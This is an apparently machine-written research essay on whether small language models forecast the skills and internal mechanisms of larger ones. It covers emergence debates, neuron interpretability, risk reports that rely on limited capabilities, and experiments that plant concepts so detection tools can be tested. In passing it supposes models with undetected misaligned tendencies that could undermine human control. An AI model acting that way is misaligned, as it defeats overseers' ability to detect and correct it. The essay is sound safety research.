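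Researchers could still predict new skills under this hypothesis. With the same exponent, the rarest skill a model learns becomes about 12 times rarer when the model gets ten times larger. If researchers knew how often the training text requires a skill, they could estimate the model size at which it will appear, even if smaller models showed no sign of it. But they would have to think of the skill and then find a way to count how often it is required, which would be hard for something like keeping track of a grader.

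The researchers tested the idea on artificial data with 500 tasks, some much more common than others. Each task was to determine whether three particular digits in a string of 100 ones and zeros added up to an odd number. The average error fell smoothly as the networks got larger, but each task had a rough size below which networks failed to learn it. The results were noisier when the researchers varied network size than when they varied the amount of data, perhaps because a network's random starting values affected which tasks it learned. So even on data built to fit the theory, size alone would only imprecisely predict which tasks a network learns.

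"The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" measured how well Pythia models of different sizes predicted about 10 million tokens of real text. For some tokens, the error dropped at a single size. For most, it fell over several sizes, which the paper attributes to several skills helping with the same prediction. This fits the hypothesis that models learn each skill abruptly, but hardly tests it, because a single skill learned gradually would produce the same curve.

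*Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) uses the quantization model to explain why the benefit of a larger model depends on how much unrepeated text is available. A model needs a minimum number of examples to learn a rare skill, and repeating the same text doesn't add new ones. A series of small models trained on too little text could therefore lack a skill that models of the same size would have learned from more text.

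Other theories disagree about what sets the order in which models learn skills. According to *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), the quantization model predicts well how error falls with model size, but usually underestimates how quickly it falls during training. The paper's alternative is a "domino" model, in which each skill starts to improve once the one before it is mostly learned. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites evidence, from copies of language models saved during training, that the models learn component tasks before the tasks that combine them. If this is generally true, small models could give warning of a combined task even when the ability to do it appears abruptly, provided researchers recognise what the components might combine to form.

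### When the choice of score creates the jump

Some of the jumps may come from the way researchers score the models. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, start from a model that must get $L$ tokens right for its answer to count. If it gets each token right with probability $p$, independently of the others, then

$$\text{accuracy} \approx p^L.$$

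The table shows what happens to accuracy as $p$ improves.

| Chance of getting each token right | Accuracy on 5-token answers | Accuracy on 20-token answers |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 0.0001% |
| 70% | 17% | 0.08% |
| 90% | 59% | 12% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% |

The first two models would probably both score zero on a test of 100 questions with 20-token answers, although one is clearly better. Anyone who saw only these scores would think the ability had appeared suddenly. Multiple-choice tests can produce the same effect, because a model gets no credit for assigning the right option a higher probability until that option becomes the most likely one.

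Schaeffer and colleagues tested whether arithmetic ability appears suddenly as models grow, using four GPT-3 models with 350 million to 175 billion parameters. Accuracy seemed to jump with size on problems with answers of four or five digits. But when they counted the errors in the same answers, the models improved steadily with size. When they added more test questions, even the smallest model did better than chance. They also found that more than 92% of the claims of sudden abilities on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, relied on two scores, exact match and multiple choice.

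The same problem affects research on models' internals, because studies often report whether a mechanism is present or absent. For example, the partial mechanism for choosing "an" in the mid-sized Qwen-3 models would count as absent on a strict test. A mechanism with several parts could also behave like the 20-token answer, almost always failing until every part works well.

The jump can still be harmful. If the 20 steps made up an attack on a computer system, and any failed step ruined the attack, the system's owner would care that the attack's success rate rose from 12% to 82%, however smoothly the single steps had improved. Researchers who measure the steps separately can anticipate that rise.

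### What remains in dispute

Some jumps in performance remain even when the score is changed. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) followed models through training and tested them on two sets of exam questions, using continuous scores such as the probability of the right answer. Performance still began to improve only after the average error in predicting text fell below a certain level. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, also disputes the argument that jumps result from the choice of metric. It lists modular arithmetic, facts about chemical elements, and French-to-English translation among the tasks where progress still looks discontinuous.

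If a model's level of error matters more than its size, a small model trained for longer might show an ability before anyone trains a bigger model. But researchers would still have to know which ability to test for, and a small model may never reach a frontier model's level of error.

*Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) takes the middle position that the answer depends on the task and on how the model learned it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (October 2026) still described it as contested whether these abilities appear suddenly. The metric argument seems right about many of the original examples but wrong as a general rule.

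The metric argument concerns a model's outputs, which can improve smoothly while the model changes how it produces them. This is a further difficulty for safety, and neither side's scores can resolve it. For example, a model could get better at addition by memorising more sums, then switch to calculating them, without a visible break in its score. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) suggests that a claim of sudden appearance should hold up when researchers change the score, the prompt and the selection of examples, and when they examine the mechanism. Examining the mechanism requires the kind of interventions that researchers have so far used at several model sizes for only a few mechanisms.

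### How a model's internals change with size

Some evidence from inside models suggests gradual growth as models get larger. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku reuses a larger share of its features across languages than a smaller model does. But a comparison of only two models can't show whether that share rises steadily or jumps somewhere in between.

Cammarata's essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* looks at image models across more sizes. Its working hypothesis is that neurons branch as networks get larger, so a small network's single car neuron divides into neurons for particular cars in a larger one. Cammarata found the networks broadly readable at every size. If frontier language models grow this way too, many of their concepts should be more specific versions of concepts recognisable in a smaller model.

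A feature in a smaller model may still give little idea of what will develop from it in a larger one. Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", later "diy", and then the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Each step makes sense in hindsight, but someone who knew only the first could hardly have predicted the last. This neuron was observed as it developed during training, so it is weaker evidence about differences between small and large models.

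Other researchers have tested parts of the essay's case. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. In the essay's companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) measured how many neurons a model needs for each token by keeping the most active ones in an open Qwen model with 35 billion parameters and switching off the rest. When they kept about 8% of the neurons in the parts they tested, the model's error rose by only 2.9%.

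Those results came from one model, so *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same limit on error to 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. In all four families of standard design, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the number of neurons needed rose, and the largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many per token as the smallest. Following every step of the larger model's work would therefore mean examining many more neurons, even if each were easy to understand.

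In *Do neurons specialize more as models grow larger?*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) looked for neurons that behave similarly in independently trained models, including language models of up to 30 billion parameters. Larger models had more of these shared neurons, which were also more selective, responding to single concepts. However, their number grew more slowly than the total number of neurons, so they made up a smaller share of larger networks.

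This partly supports both sides. As the set of shared neurons grows, researchers can apply more of what they learn from one model to another. But the set of unmatched neurons grows faster, and researchers can learn little about it by comparing models. Some of these neurons may just represent familiar concepts in a different arrangement.

An early sign can also be misleading. In the rhyme studies, probes could detect the upcoming rhyme at the line break in the largest models of three families, but only Gemma-3 also had a working mechanism.

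Training also changes between generations of models. In OLMo, the ability to report injected concepts appeared after training on pairs of answers, with no change in size. Small models could fail to give warning of an ability like this if their developers had not trained them in the same way as the large one.

### Why limited capabilities are a temporary reassurance

Developers already use their experience with earlier models to judge the safety of new ones. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the company's models are very unlikely to have severe, unknown misalignment that affects their behaviour across many situations. One of its four supporting claims is that experience with earlier Anthropic models makes this unlikely. It also lists as a limitation that relevant capabilities and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale". If they did, experience with earlier models would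 be much weaker evidence.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, a group that evaluates AI systems. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was indeed low as of July 2026. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities rather than on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report.

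Limited capabilities are a good reason to expect little harm from a particular model, but they offer less support as models improve. Roughly,

$$P(\text{catastrophe}) = P(\text{misaligned}) \times P(\text{catastrophe}\mid\text{misaligned}).$$

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous tendency that nobody has found, and a 1 in 1,000 chance that a model with that tendency could cause a catastrophe. The risk of catastrophe is then 1 in 10,000. If a more capable model with the tendency had a 1 in 10 chance of being able to cause one, the risk would be 1 in 100, even if the model were no more likely to have the tendency. To keep the risk at 1 in 10,000, researchers would need evidence that cut the chance of a dangerous tendency from 10% to 0.1%.

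When METR reviewed a report on Claude Opus 4 in 2025, its confidence also rested partly on that model's limited capabilities and on experience with previous models. By November 2026, capability limits looked less reassuring. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of July 15 were low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automating AI research. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk even a few months ahead.

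As models become more capable, the case for their safety has to rest more on what researchers know about their tendencies. If researchers learn about those tendencies mostly from earlier, smaller models, that case depends heavily on whether the evidence also holds for newer, larger ones.

### Experiments that could decide the matter

Researchers could test whether smaller models give early warning by registering predictions about a larger model before anyone examines it. They would need a family of models in several sizes, all trained in the same way on the same text. After studying every model but the largest, they would write down which mechanisms they expect it to have, how strongly each one will affect its output, and how confident they are. Another team would then run interventions on the largest model to check the predictions.

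The forecasts should beat simple rules, such as assuming that the next model will have whatever the last one had. That rule could easily be right most of the time. If it were right on 70% of predictions, it would take roughly 50 predictions to show clearly that a method that was right on 85% was better and not just lucky. Researchers should also score new mechanisms separately, since a method could do well overall by predicting the familiar ones while missing every new one.

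A list of predictions covers only mechanisms that someone has thought of. The second team should also search the largest model without the list, using model diffing and natural language autoencoders, and count the important mechanisms that nobody predicted. Many accurate predictions and few unpredicted mechanisms would be good evidence that smaller models give early warning. If the predictions were accurate but the search also found many unpredicted mechanisms, that would suggest that smaller models give warning only about known concepts.

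In another experiment, researchers would plant a concept in a larger model but not in a smaller one, and test whether tools tuned on the smaller model find it. They would make all their choices on the smaller model, including which layer to read, how large a dictionary to train and what counts as an alarm. They would then apply the tools unchanged to several larger models, without knowing which ones contained the concept. The models without it would show how often the tools raise false alarms.

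If the tools failed to find the concept in the large model, it might be because the concept is hard to find at any size. To check this, the researchers would also need to plant it in a copy of the small model, after finishing their tuning, and run the same search there. If the tools found the concept in the small copy but not in the large model, size would be the likely reason.

The nearest existing work compares models before and after fine-tuning. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) compared the neurons of fine-tuned models with those of the base models, which helped an auditor find behaviours that researchers had planted. The paper also found that fine-tuning reuses functions the neurons already had, so a concept planted by fine-tuning may be easier to find than one that forms during a large model's initial training.

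Researchers could run a harder and more realistic version based on the quantization model. They would add an invented category to the initial training text at several frequencies and look for a frequency at which the large model learns to use the category and the small model doesn't. The small model would then lack the concept because it had learned more useful things first, as the theory proposes. Training a whole family of models from scratch would cost much more than fine-tuning, but it would be feasible at the size of the Pythia models. It would also test whether frequency predicts when a concept appears.
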